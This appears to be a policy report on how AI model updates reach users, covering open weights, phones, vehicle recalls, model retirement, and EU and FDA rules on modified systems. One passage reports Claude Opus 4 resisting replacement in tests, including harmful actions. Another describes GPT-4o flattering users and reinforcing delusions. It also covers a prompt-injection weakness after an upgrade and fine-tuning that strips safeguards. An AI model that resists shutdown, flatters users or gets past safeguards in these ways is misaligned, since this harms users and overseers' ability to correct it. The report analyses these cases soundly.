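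Developers have to filter data before training, so filtering can't deal with a danger they recognise only after release. Someone who already has the removed information can also put it in the prompt. The title of *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) suggests that defences meant to stop users from fine-tuning a safeguard away are vulnerable to simple attacks.

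These defences are hard to compare because each paper has tended to use its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by testing 21 open models, including some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. It calls evaluation in the field a crisis. A developer about to publish weights can't assume that a claim of tamper resistance is true, and can't correct the mistake after release if the claim turns out to be wrong.

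Open weights do have one advantage for safety, because users can repair their own copies. Suppose a hospital finds that its model gives the wrong dose of a drug for children. If it has the weights, it can retrain the model, add a filter and test the result on its own cases. It doesn't have to wait for the developer, and nobody can retire the model or change it without the hospital's knowledge. A customer of a closed model can add a filter too, but depends on the provider for any change to the weights.

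The argument works best for a capable organisation that wants its model to be safe. A small clinic may not know about the fault or have anyone who can correct it. The hospital's repair also doesn't reach other copies unless the hospital publishes the new weights and others install them. Retraining can cause regressions, and *TamperBench* includes harmless fine-tuning among its tests because it too can weaken safeguards. People who want the dangerous behaviour have no reason to repair anything, so self-repair mainly prevents accidents.

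### Phones and computers

Apple, Google and Microsoft also put models on their customers' devices, but these companies control the software that installs the models. The models are small enough to run without an internet connection, and the user's data stays on the device. The three companies differ in how much they let the device's owner decide.

Apple's model comes with the operating system. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* explains that installing iOS 26.4, released early in 2026, changed the model and that iOS 27 changes it again. The February 2026 update also revised the guardrails so that they block harmless content less often. Someone who stays on iOS 26.3 keeps the earlier model, so Apple's reach depends on how many people install system updates.

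App developers therefore have to support several models at once. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* recommends testing each prompt on the old and new models and, if the results differ, keeping a separate prompt for each. A developer who writes the prompts into the app has to release a new version to change them, while one who keeps them on a server can change them quickly, try them on a few users and roll them back. Server-side prompts can also correct some faults on phones that still have the old model, provided those phones connect to the server.

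The Chrome browser leaves less to the user. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser measures the computer's graphics performance and downloads a larger or smaller version of the Gemini Nano model, or none if the hardware is too weak. Chrome checks for a new model each time it starts, downloads the whole model in the background and switches over without a restart. If disk space runs low, Chrome deletes the model, even while a website is using it, and doesn't download it again until a site or app needs it.

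Automatic installation increases reach because many owners would put off installing an update themselves, but some would have liked to choose. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* covers the complaints that followed reports of Chrome quietly using up to 4GB of storage for its models. Google replied that Gemini Nano powers security features such as scam detection. That is a good reason to install it by default, though Google could have told users about the download without losing much reach.

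On Android phones, a system service called AICore manages model updates and safety filters so that individual apps don't have to, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*. But Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* notes that different devices run different versions of the model. 9to5Google (2026) reported in April that Gemini Nano 4 would arrive on new flagship phones later that year. If a safety improvement exists only in the newest model, owners of older phones may have to buy a new phone to get it.

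Microsoft delivers its Phi Silica model through Windows Update. According to Microsoft's *KB5124880* (2026), the notice for an August version, the update installs automatically, but only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a special processor for AI. It also requires the latest general Windows update, so a computer that is behind on ordinary updates misses the model update too.

#### Why add-ons need retraining

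Even when a new model reaches a device, it may not work with the add-ons that developers made for the old one. The most common kind is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for one task. An adapter made by the usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights *W* of a layer unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices, *B* and *A*. For an input *x*, the layer then computes

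(*W* + *BA*)*x*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 16 columns wide and *A* is 16 rows high, together they contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Because adapters are this small, they take few computing resources to train, and several apps can share one base model.

Training fits *B* and *A* to correct the outputs of one particular *W*. If the company replaces *W*, the old correction may be wrong for the new model. *The Adapter Compatibility Cliff* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog tianpan.co, describes two ways this can fail. If the new layers have a different size, the matrices don't fit and the program crashes, which is the safer failure because someone will notice it. If the layers have the same size, the program keeps running but its answers get worse, and the developer may hear about it only from users.

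Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* told developers to train a separate adapter for each version of its toolkit, which matched a particular range of operating systems. Each adapter took up about 160MB and needed 100 to 1,000 examples for a simple task, or more than 5,000 for a complex one. Apple no longer supports adapters from system 27 onwards, according to a reply in the *Adapter Training Toolkit* thread on its developer forum.

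An update to the base model can therefore make an app less safe. For example, a counselling app might use an adapter that teaches Apple's model to recognise signs of a crisis and give a helpline number. When a user installs iOS 27, the app would get a better general model but lose that training. The developer would have to reproduce the behaviour with a prompt or use another model, and retest it before users upgrade.

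Google reduces this problem by training adapters itself for common features such as summarising and proofreading. *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025) describes how the company tests each new model in every supported language, using human raters, statistical measures and other language models, then trains a new adapter for any feature that needs one. When Chrome downloads a new base model, it also downloads new adapters for the features that depend on them. An outside developer with a specialised adapter still has to test and retrain it alone. Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* gives a training time of 45 to 60 minutes, but recommends at least a few thousand examples and careful testing for new risks.

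### Vehicle recalls by software

Figures on reach are better for cars than for phones because manufacturers report safety recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Many recalls no longer require a garage visit. In April 2026, Tesla began sending a fix for a delay in the rear-view camera picture to 218,868 cars with its older Hardware 3 computer. More than 99.92% had installed it by the time the recall became public in May, according to Fox Business' *Tesla recalls more than 218K vehicles over rearview image issue*, leaving at most about 175 cars without the fix. *Tesla Backup Cameras Repaired Before Recall Announced* reports that Tesla wasn't due to mail the recall letters until July.

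Reach close to 100% doesn't mean that an update works. The best-known example is Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers appeared to have misused Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed while the driver supervises. Tesla agreed that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy, as NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out, had five parts:

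- an optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the lever and switches it off completely if the driver takes over the steering;
- stricter checks on the driver's attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways;
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings;
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models.

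In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update issued under Recall 23V838 was enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already in use when they were updated, and owners could reverse it, so a car with the new software might not have the full protection. NHTSA's testers found that drivers could change the setting while driving. They also found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began if the cabin camera was covered.

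The tests are stronger evidence than the crash count. Twenty crashes show that the update didn't prevent every crash of the kind it was meant to address, but not whether such crashes became rarer. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly distance driven with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. It also asked about other changes Tesla had released outside the recall, including one to reduce skidding on wet roads. If crashes became rarer after both updates, simply comparing the periods before and after couldn't show which update had helped.

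NHTSA can also accept a software fix without proving that it removed the fault. In April 2026, it closed an investigation of about 2.59 million Teslas with a feature that lets owners move the car remotely in car parks. Tesla had sent out updates to detect obstacles and blocked cameras, and the known incidents had caused only minor damage. The agency did not conclude that the feature had no defect, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. In July, NHTSA also closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

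#### Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, owns its whole fleet, so it can update every car without another owner's consent. Its recall over school buses shows that this ability does not guarantee safety. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After stopping for a school bus, a car could wrongly determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop sign was still out.

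The first known case came on 22 September, and Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. The company began installing a fix on 5 November and had it on all 3,067 cars by 17 November. It decided on a formal recall only in December.

A year later, NHTSA opened an investigation into the fix. Most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is also examining an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, though police don't see every violation. NHTSA has not yet established whether the original fault remained after the update or other faults cause the same behaviour.

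Waymo has filed four more software recalls since May 2026. The table shows the position when each recall became public.

| Fault | Immediate restriction | Software fix |
|---|---|---|
| Driving into flooded roads (May) | Tighter weather limits and new maps for 3,791 cars | In development |
| Entering freeway construction zones (June) | No freeway driving for 3,871 cars | In development |
| Entering closed freeway lanes (November) | No freeway driving | In development |
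| Forgetting a police officer's hand signal (November) | None reported | Complete on 6 November |

Restricting where the cars can drive is much faster than correcting how they drive. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits on 20 April, the day of the first flooding incident. NHTSA confirmed that every affected car had the interim update that day. The hand-signal fix took about six months from the crash that prompted it. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that in that crash the car had stopped for an officer, then moved off when traffic blocked its view of him.

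A restriction protects people only while it lasts. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports at least 13 construction-zone incidents before the June recall. Waymo had taken its cars off freeways by then, but they later returned, and AutoSpies reports 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The fleet had an excellent connection throughout, but Waymo still had no finished fix to send.

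#### Tesla's older computers

The computer in Tesla's Hardware 3 cars limits which software updates they can run. Tesla stopped producing this hardware in January 2024. From early 2025, its Full Self-Driving software, which steers and navigates under the driver's supervision, stayed at version 12.6 on these cars while those with Hardware 4 moved to version 14. The newest Hardware 3 cars were about a year old when they fell behind.

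The main obstacle is memory bandwidth, which is how fast the processor can fetch data such as the model's weights. *特斯拉确认：HW3版Model S/X即将迎来FSD V14 Lite* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts Hardware 3's bandwidth at about 15% of Hardware 4's. A driving model must make new decisions many times a second, so a model too large for the hardware would react too late.

Tesla responded by making a smaller model that imitates the large one's decisions, a technique called distillation. It released this model, version 14 Lite, to a few Model 3 and Model Y owners in June 2026 and to more over the summer. Tesla's head of AI called "significantly improved safety" its biggest benefit, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises Premarket*, but the article gives no crash figures to support this. If he is right, owners of older cars went well over a year without a safety improvement that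 better hardware could have given them sooner.

Older Model S and Model X cars did not get FSD v14 Lite until October. Schock (2026), in *FSD v14 Lite erreicht erstmals das alte Tesla Model S/X*, reports that their version still lacked some functions, such as reversing and choosing where to park on arrival. The rear-camera fix had been installed that April on almost every car with the same generation of computer. Whether a device can run an update therefore depends on the size of the update as well as the age of the device, so a company can't predict how many devices a new AI model will reach from how many a small fix reached.

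Distillation can't close the whole gap. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in 2026 that Hardware 3 could not support unsupervised driving, although Tesla had for years marketed cars with this computer as having the hardware for full autonomy. Owners who want that capability can trade in their car or wait for Tesla to offer a replacement computer, cameras and wiring.

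## Commercial lock-in: why reachable old versions stay in use

A company that calls a model over the internet can use the newest version without buying new hardware, unlike a Tesla owner with an old computer, because the model runs on the provider's chips. The company can often switch by changing one name in its program, but many companies keep calling the old model. The cost of switching keeps them with a product they would otherwise leave, which economists call lock-in.

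### What an upgrade costs the customer

Developers usually write prompts by trial and error on one model, and a prompt that works well on that model may work badly on the next. The failures can be hard to notice. According to news.baeke.info (2026), a replacement model can leave out data fields or call tools in a different order without crashing anything or raising error rates. A company that switches models therefore has to retest its whole product.

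*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio moves its product to a new model. Staff run a set of tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail and repeat until every test passes. They then check that the product's ordinary workload still runs correctly. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

Larger companies have to repeat the work for each product. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) comes from a company with more than a dozen products that use language models, and each product has to move to a new model about once a year. The replacement must match the old model's quality, respond quickly enough in every region and not cost much more. At two weeks per product, a dozen migrations would take one team almost half the year.

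*When the Model Retires* (2026) measured code changes in open-source applications, including 3,931 migrations linked to a model's retirement. The typical migration was small, but the work grew quickly with the application's complexity.

| Type of application | Median files changed | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agents with tools | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval | 7 | 155 |
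| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuned applications need the most work because, like adapters on phones, they must be retrained for the new model. They made up only 2% of the total, while 78% used prompts alone. The figures also leave out the time developers spent testing, which may be the larger burden for a company with paying customers. The study classes 58–74% of migrations as reactive, depending on the type of application, so most developers seem to wait until a model's retirement forces them to move.

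In regulated industries, a new version that passes the company's own tests may still need approval from a bank's risk department or a medical regulator, and the old version stays in use while they decide. Contracts can also delay an upgrade. Microsoft offers new models first through its worldwide service and last in deployments confined to one region, so a company that has promised to keep its customers' data in one country may have to wait.

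Finally, users may prefer the old model. A company that upgrades risks losing them, and they may not care that the new version scores better on safety tests.

### How much use stays on old versions

Users move much of their AI traffic to other models without being forced to. *State of AI* (2026), a study of requests through the gateway OpenRouter, found that two DeepSeek models handled more than half of the text processed by open models in late 2024. A year later, no open model handled more than 25%, and some new models had reached large-scale use within weeks. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found similar turnover in other traffic.

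But these are shares of a growing market. If total traffic grows tenfold while an old model's share falls from 50% to 5%, the old model still handles as many requests as before. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old and new versions in use at the same time, and suggests that companies keep a version once they have tested and tuned their product for it. According to the paper, its data cover only one period, so they can't show how long customers take to leave an old version.

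OpenAI (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o, an old model, each day in January 2026. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so the share among them was higher. If one user in 20 paid, for example, it would be 2%.

### Why providers retire old models

A provider has to keep every model it offers loaded on its chips. A model whose weights fill eight chips occupies at least those eight, whether customers send ten requests an hour or ten thousand. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number of models served. Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones.

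Serving old models also takes staff time. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists customer support, evaluation and safety monitoring among the costs of each extra model. A provider that finds a new jailbreak has to test it on every model it still serves, and any probes have to be trained separately for each model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives falling usage, better reliability and a simpler choice for developers as reasons for past retirements.

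### Retirement policies

The table shows the main rules in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's *Gemini deprecations* and the equivalent pages from OpenAI and Microsoft.

| Provider | Minimum notice | After retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Requests fail |
| OpenAI | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised ones, sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Google's Gemini API | No fixed period | Requests fail or go to a newer model |
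| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days by email, with a retirement date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead | Standard deployments upgrade automatically unless the customer opts out; others fail |

OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to give less notice if a model has a safety, security or compliance problem. Microsoft doesn't grant extensions, and it names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best one available.

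In practice, notice periods have been short. Anthropic gave 189 days for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but each of its five retirement announcements in 2026 gave 60 to 62 days. Tursio's first migration would have used up all of that time. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models in its API on 14 January 2027. Its policy is to give six months' notice for generally available models, and it gives no reason for the difference on its deprecation page. A user complained in the title of a thread on the OpenAI community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

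Google has moved its retirement dates several times. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a customer was preparing for a deadline of 17 June 2026 while the successors were still only previews. By June, Google had moved the earliest retirement date to 16 October. On 2 November, it announced that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google gave even less notice for Gemini 4 Argon, redirecting its requests to another model 14 days after the announcement.

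Rerouting avoids an outage, but it can put a product on a model that the product's developer has never tested. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google warned that the new model also required changes to customers' programs. An error message is more disruptive, but the developer knows that something has changed.

### Different dates at different hosts

A model can stay in use after its developer retires it. Amazon Bedrock, for example, listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it in April 2026. The developer Cohere retired the March 2024 version of Command R on 15 September 2025. Abraham and Bucknall found that Bedrock kept it until 19 August 2026, 338 days later, and that neither Amazon nor Cohere published a notice explaining the difference.

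The extra time helps customers who need it. But if a developer retires a model because of a safety problem, the problem remains wherever another host still offers the model. Customers may also assume that the developer still maintains a model it has stopped serving.

Hosts can also drop a model before its developer retires it. GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would stop offering Claude Opus 4.1 on 17 February 2026, almost six months before Anthropic retired it. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic plans to keep available until at least July 2027. DigitalOcean normally gives customers only 14 days' notice before removing a model.

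The differences are larger for fine-tuned models. Microsoft plans to run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 until October 2027, nine months after OpenAI shuts down its own. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, eight days before the shutdown, so a customer with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 can't leave the retraining until the last week.

### The dispute over GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). OpenAI removed it in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, and had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

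Users protested the loss of GPT-4o under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts and found signs of personal attachment to the model in 27%. Others had built their work around it, and one wrote that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". Many objected mainly to having no choice. The sample covers people who joined the protest, not GPT-4o users in general.

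OpenAI soon restored the model for paying users. Nairametrics (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised ample notice before any future retirement. OpenAI then adjusted the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. Business and education customers could still use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

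Some arguments for removing GPT-4o concerned safety. VentureBeat reported that one critic, Terre, considered the model especially prone to flattering users, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing delusions. Terre saw users' campaign against its retirement as evidence of how good it had become at pleasing people. GPT-5.2 had additional guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kinds of relationships some users had formed with GPT-4o.

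The protesters' accounts also raise a safety concern about sudden removal. Some people used GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning" after the August switch. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as a form of grief, but notes that no earlier study had measured whether the newer models were colder, as users claimed.

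If users depend on a model that flatters them, the provider has good reason to retire it, and to do so gradually. OpenAI had promised ample notice but gave only fifteen days. An earlier announcement would have given people time to find other support, and OpenAI could have limited the most harmful conversations in the meantime.

OpenAI's announcement cited low usage and improvements to newer models as reasons for the removal, and did not mention flattery. Developers could keep building on GPT-4o after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Four days later, OpenAI withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version based on ChatGPT's model, but two dated snapshots remain available until 14 January 2027. A user who misses GPT-4o could reach one of these snapshots through another company's companion app, possibly with fewer protections than in ChatGPT.

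### Preserving retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is much cheaper than serving a model. Stored weights let researchers study old models and let the company bring one back if its replacement is worse. But customers can't use stored weights, so the promise doesn't reduce the cost of migrating.

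Anthropic also gives a safety reason for preserving model weights. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical arguments, but resorted to harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make this behavior less likely. The company also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, partly because it is uncertain whether models have interests that matter morally. The evidence so far shows that the behavior can occur in tests, but does not show that preserving weights reduces it.

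Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says paying Claude.ai users can still choose the model and developers can request API access. The company does not promise to do the same for other models, because of the cost.

### When staying put is cheaper for the firm

Suppose an upgrade would cost a firm $200,000. Over the next year, it would reduce the firm's own expected losses by $50,000 and other people's by $400,000, for instance because the firm's assistant would leak less personal data. If *C* is the cost, *b* the firm's benefit and *e* the benefit to everyone else, the firm gains from upgrading only if

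*b* > *C*

while society as a whole gains if

*b* + *e* > *C*

The firm would lose $150,000 by upgrading, so it stays on the old version even though society would gain $250,000 from the upgrade. The firm's managers may fully understand the risk and still not upgrade, because most of the benefit goes to people who aren't paying for it.

#### Forced retirement

If the provider retires the old version, the firm has to upgrade or leave, and in this example upgrading produces the full $250,000 gain. But the same deadline applies to every customer. For a firm whose upgrade costs the same but saves other people only $20,000, a forced upgrade causes a net loss of $130,000. A short deadline may also lead firms to skip tests. And if another host still offers the old model, as Bedrock did with Command R, a firm can move there and continue using it, so the risk remains.

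#### Longer parallel running

Running both versions for longer gives customers more time to test and lets them combine the migration with other planned work. But in the example, each month of delay costs the firm and other people $37,500 in expected losses. Three extra months cost $112,500, so they are worthwhile only if they cut migration costs by more than that, before counting the provider's own costs. A long overlap is hard to justify for a model with a serious safety problem.

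#### Price differences

A provider could charge more for the old version. A surcharge of just over $150,000 a year would persuade the firm to upgrade, while a firm with an unusually difficult migration could pay to keep the old version. Ideally, the surcharge would equal the expected harm to other people, but providers rarely know that figure, and the people harmed wouldn't receive the money. Providers also have a commercial reason to keep the surcharge low if customers could move to a competitor. OpenAI may offer some developers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, which lets a customer with enough money use the model for longer.

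#### Liability

If the firm had to compensate people for a share *s* of their losses, it would upgrade when

$50,000 + $400,000*s* > $200,000

or when *s* exceeds 37.5%. Liability has the advantage that the firm, which knows its own costs, makes the decision. But people can claim only if they discover the harm and can trace it to the firm. If they recover a quarter of their losses, the upgrade is worth $150,000 to the firm and it still stays put. Tracing harm to an outdated model is particularly difficult when outsiders can't tell which version and which filters produced an answer.

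#### Safety fixes for old snapshots

Operating system companies often release security fixes for old versions, so customers can stay safe without moving to the newest one. Model providers generally don't release such fixes for old models' weights. Anthropic and OpenAI both define "legacy" models as ones that no longer receive updates. Microsoft applies security patches to the software that runs a model, but says these patches don't affect the model's outputs, so they can't improve its refusals.

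A provider could retrain the old model slightly and release it as a new snapshot, but even a small change can cause regressions, so customers would have to repeat their tests. The provider would also have another version to maintain. Updating a classifier in front of the old model is easier and needs no work from customers.

If such a classifier prevented 60% of the avoidable losses, it would save the firm $30,000 and other people $240,000. Upgrading would then bring only $180,000 in further benefits, less than its $200,000 cost, so staying on the old version would be better for society as well as for the firm. A partial fix can therefore make a delay reasonable, but only if the classifier can recognise the problem, which is easier for instructions on making a weapon than for subtle flattery.

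The best response to a known safety problem in an old version is probably to update the classifier immediately and set a fixed retirement date. The classifier reduces the harm while customers test the replacement, and the date stops them from postponing the migration every year. If no classifier can catch the problem, the provider has a stronger case for a short deadline.

### Pinning as a safety measure

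These calculations assume that the new version is safer, but a newer model can be less safe in a particular product. In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, Guangshuo Zang, an engineer at Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, reports that a customer upgraded its agent from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and its resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that the model reads) fell from 94% to 71%. Zang attributes the drop to the new model's greater tendency to follow instructions literally, including those in retrieved documents.

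After the upgrade, 29% of attacks succeeded, up from 6%. The customer corrected the problem with an output classifier, stricter tool controls and a new system prompt. This is one case from a company that sells such tests, so it doesn't show how often upgrades reduce safety. But it shows why customers need time to test an upgrade. If the provider had upgraded the agent automatically, attackers could have used the weakness before anyone noticed it.

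Pinning also lets companies upgrade at different times, so the first to upgrade can report a fault before the others switch. If they all used an alias, a bad update would reach them all at once. But if every company waits for another to find the faults, they all delay the improvements without learning anything.

A pinned model's protection weakens with age because its weights stay the same while attackers find and share new ways to exploit them. A company can limit this risk by pinning for a fixed period, testing each new version in that time, and rerunning its own safety tests whenever the provider changes a classifier. Zang also recommends enforcing permissions outside the model, so they apply whichever version the company uses.

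## Substantial modification: when an updated system must be assessed again

Most companies that test a new model before switching to it do so by choice. For some products, such as medical devices and cars, the law requires an assessment before sale, and the company must decide after each update whether that assessment is still valid.

An assessment covers only one version of a system. If a provider could change anything afterwards, it could get a safe system approved and then make it dangerous. But requiring a new assessment for every change would delay safety fixes as well as risky features. If a provider retrained a classifier every week and waited three months for approval of each version, the classifier in use would always be about 13 updates behind. Lawmakers therefore try to separate routine changes from substantial modifications, which are large enough to require a new assessment.

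### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies this idea to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants and AI in some regulated products, including medical devices. Before selling one, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which compares the system with the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it does one of two things:

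- It affects the system's compliance with those requirements.
- It changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, but the work involved is often limited. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems for recruitment, education and most other uses the Act lists as high-risk do the assessment themselves, without an outside body. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company need not repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect.

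Deciding which changes count as substantial modifications is harder. CERRE gives the example of a retailer whose software ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video interviews, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other cases are less clear. The retailer might retrain the software on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly changes its accuracy for different groups. It might lower the shortlist cut-off in the settings, without changing any code. Or the vendor might replace the language model inside the product.

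The Act's wording doesn't settle these cases. Its definition covers changes that affect compliance. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces the Act's explanatory text, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Read literally, either version could cover an improvement, so a retailer that made its software fairer might need a new assessment. The test in the general product guide, which uses the same concept, is whether the change has created a different hazard or raised the level of risk, and most improvements would not meet it.

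CERRE wants the Commission's forthcoming guidelines to keep routine updates outside the definition of substantial modification, because companies might otherwise avoid improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave the project support or input, and they would benefit from a narrow definition. The argument is still good, since a small company would find repeated assessments even harder to afford.

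A narrow definition lets small changes add up without triggering a new assessment. If the retailer's software wrongly rejects 5% of qualified older applicants and each monthly update adds 0.3 percentage points, no single update looks substantial, but the rate reaches 8.6% after a year. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. The provider could do much the same by comparing each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally assessed.

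When a provider releases an update to some users first, regulators could treat this as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. If regulators treated the staged release as deployment, a substantially modified system would need its new assessment before even 1% of users saw it. The Act allows providers to test high-risk systems on real users, but requires a testing plan, registration and the consent of the people involved.

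If a customer makes a substantial modification, the customer becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The retailer would then have to assess the modified software, and the vendor would have to give the retailer information and technical access. CERRE notes that the Act does not appear to require the retailer to tell the vendor about the change.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

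### Planning changes in advance

The definition excludes changes that the provider planned in its first assessment, so a provider can include future updates in that assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience with this approach. Since December 2022, federal law has explicitly allowed it to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. FDA guidance divides a plan for AI software into three parts:

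1. A description of the intended changes, such as retraining the software on images from a new type of scanner.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests, the pass marks and the way users will receive and learn about the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the updated software passes the tests. Any other change is still subject to the ordinary rules, which require a new application if the change is significant.

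Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised with such a plan in February 2020, was an early example. The software analyses live ultrasound images of the heart and guides the user in moving the probe until the image is good enough for a diagnosis. In one of the studies the FDA considered, eight nurses who were not ultrasound specialists took images with the software's help, and five cardiologists judged the quality of the images.

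In a hypothetical case, the manufacturer of such software wants to retrain it on more images of patients with obesity, who are harder to scan. Under its plan, it must test the new version on 500 scans kept out of the training and have cardiologists grade the results. It may release the new version only if at least 90% of the images are usable and no patient group's score falls by more than two points. If the new version scores 93% overall but its score for women is four points below the old version's, it fails, and the old version stays in use. The plan would not let the manufacturer add a feature that diagnoses heart failure, because that is a different use.

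Such a plan lets the regulator examine the test once, and the manufacturer can then release several updates without waiting. It works best when the manufacturer can predict the change and measure success. A plan could still cover jailbreaks that nobody can predict by specifying the response to them. For example, the company could retrain its classifier on any confirmed attack, then release it if it catches 95% of new examples and the refusal rate for harmless requests rises by no more than half a percentage point. Sangfor already uses a similar rule for its own classifier updates. But the broader the plan, the more the regulator relies on the company to apply it honestly.

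A plan for one product can also miss effects on another. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one program to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The second program reacts to smaller changes in patients whom the first has rated high-risk. The first program's vendor recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows. If this moves some patients from the high-risk group to the low-risk group, their alarms will sound later, even though the alarm program has not changed. The recalibration may not count as a substantial modification of either product, so the hospital would have to test the two together to find the problem.

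### Cars and connected products

UN Regulation 156, which the EU, Japan and other members of a UN agreement apply to vehicle software, regulates the manufacturer's update process as well as the car. To sell new models, a manufacturer needs a three-year certificate for its process. Before each update, it must determine whether the new software affects anything that the authorities approved, such as the brakes or steering. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority before releasing the update.

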